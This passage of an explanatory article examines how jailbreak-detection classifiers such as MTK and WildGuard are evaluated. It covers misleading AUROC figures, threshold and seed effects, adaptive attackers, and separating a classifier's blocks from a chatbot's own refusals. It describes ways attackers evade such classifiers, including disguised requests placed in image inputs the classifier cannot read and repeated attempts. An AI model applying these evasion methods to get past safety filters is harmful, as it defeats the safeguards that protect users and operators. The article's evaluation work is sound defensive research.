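A good AUROC can also hide failures on one kind of attack. On Llama 2, MTK has an AUROC of 0.942 for one jailbreak family but catches only 11.4% of it at the 5% false-alarm budget. This can happen when the attack scores are bunched together. If every attack scored higher than exactly 94% of harmless messages, the AUROC would be 0.94, but the detector would miss every attack because a 5% budget sets the threshold above 95% of harmless messages. MTK is close to this extreme on Llama 2, where raising false alarms from 5.4% to 7.6% would increase detection from 11.4% to 100%.

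At a stricter limit of 1% false alarms, none of the four detectors caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average, although the best average AUROC was 0.962. *Gate AI* also allows at most 1% false alarms, using one threshold for all 16 benchmarks. This avoids tuning the threshold for each dataset, but the threshold still comes from those benchmarks, so operators have to check it on their own traffic.

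Tehabsim and colleagues also found that MTK's results depend on which examples are in its bank. On Llama 3, it caught 0.2% of one jailbreak family, but 100% after the team replaced 200 of the malicious examples with ones resembling that family. Replacing them with ordinary malicious examples made no difference. The targeted change also lowered average detection of the other eleven families from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, similar changes lowered detection of the other families from 47.2% to between 9.5% and 13.8%, without improving detection of the target family.

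The random seeds in MTK's public release gave unusually good results. Compared with 50 runs using other seeds, the released version had the best average AUROC on three chatbots and the second-best on the fourth. Tehabsim and colleagues don't speculate about why. A developer should report the spread over several seeds, since a single good run may overstate the results others will get.

The team didn't test guard models such as ShieldGemma, so the exact numbers don't apply to them. Some of the detectors it did test were adaptations of published ones. But any classifier whose threshold is set using curated prompts could have the same problem, which is another reason for operators to tune thresholds on their own traffic.

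### Someone who adapts to the classifier

The attacks in Tehabsim and colleagues' study came from published sets and were not adapted to evade the detectors. The team states this limit and cites earlier work in which attackers who knew about such detectors learned to avoid them. Public jailbreak collections have the same limit. People mostly wrote those prompts to get past a chatbot's own safety training, and many of the prompts are older than the classifier being tested.

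In an adaptive test, the attackers are people or software that know how the classifier works, can see its verdicts, and can change their messages in response. The result depends on how hard the attackers try, so the report should state their access, time and number of attempts. It should also give the false positive rate at the same threshold, because a classifier that flags everything would catch every attack.

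Even an unskilled attacker can get past a classifier by trying many times. If the classifier catches 99% of attempts and its errors are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Real errors aren't independent, and a skilled attacker learns from each failure, so recall on a fixed list of attempts can't be used to calculate how often attackers will succeed.

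Security researchers have learned from other defences that faulty tests can make a defence look robust. Zhang and colleagues recount how researchers showed this in 2018 for a family of defences for image classifiers, and how later work required testers to adapt their attacks to the defence. They also describe a 2026 study that ran an adaptive attacker against nine defences for language models. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, while rule-based filtering of the output held. Even a defence that holds has only been shown to resist the attackers who tested it, within the effort they made.

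### Whether the classifier or the chatbot refused

Many robustness tests measure a whole system, with a classifier in front of a chatbot that has its own safety training. If the system refuses a harmful request, the refusal may come from either part. A high refusal rate can therefore make a classifier look robust when most of the refusals come from the chatbot.

Zhang and colleagues, in their August 2026 study, separated the two. When a classifier blocks a message, the system returns a fixed sentence and the chatbot never sees the message. Counting exact copies of that sentence gives the classifier's blocks, and a language model identified the chatbot's own refusals among the remaining answers. The classifier's share is:

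share = classifier blocks / (classifier blocks + chatbot refusals)

They put WildGuard in front of two open-weight chatbots that accept text and images, InternVL3-8B and Pixtral-12B. The counts are per 100 harmful requests.

| What WildGuard received | WildGuard's blocks | Chatbot's refusals | WildGuard's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only a placeholder, because the request was in a part of the input that WildGuard can't read | 0 | All of them | 0% |
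| The disguised request, as an attacker would send it | 28 to 30 | 34 to 44 | 41 to 45% |
| The plain request behind the disguise | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

The mistake in the last row is easy to make in a test, because the dataset often stores both a disguised request and its plain version. It can't happen in real use, where the operator has only the disguised version. Zhang and colleagues found that the reference code for one defence has a single field for the prompt, so it can't distinguish what the attacker sent from the original request. They found related weaknesses in other testing software, but no published score that these weaknesses had inflated. Printing the text that reaches the classifier would reveal the mistake, and the same check finds template faults.

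The classifier's share of refusals doesn't show how much harm it prevents, because the chatbot might have refused the same messages itself. Measuring the harm prevented requires running the system with and without the classifier. In one condition, WildGuard blocked 28 messages, but InternVL3's rate of harmful answers to disguised requests fell only from 57% to 48%, which could be chance. In the other three conditions, the rate fell by 14 to 20 points. When WildGuard received the plain request instead, the apparent benefit was 38 to 59 points.

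According to Young's summary, WildGuard's developers reported a much larger benefit in their own test, where the jailbreak success rate fell from 80% to 2.4%. That test used different attacks and chatbots, so it doesn't contradict the newer result, but neither figure is a general measure of how much protection WildGuard adds.

The choice of chatbot can also hide a classifier's failure. When requests were in the part of the input that WildGuard can't read, the system with InternVL3 refused 91 of 100, and all of those refusals came from InternVL3. With Pixtral behind the same classifier, 59% of the answers were harmful, compared with 60% without any classifier. A classifier that could read the whole input cut the harmful share to 2%.

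WildGuard also flagged none of 200 harmless requests in that setting, but only because it gave the same verdict every time, so its false positive rate of zero is not a sign of good performance. Zhang and colleagues used 100 prompts per condition and two chatbots for the main comparison, so the exact shares may not hold elsewhere. An operator can easily repeat the comparison with its own chatbot by counting the fixed refusal sentences in the saved responses and running the same prompts with the classifier turned off.
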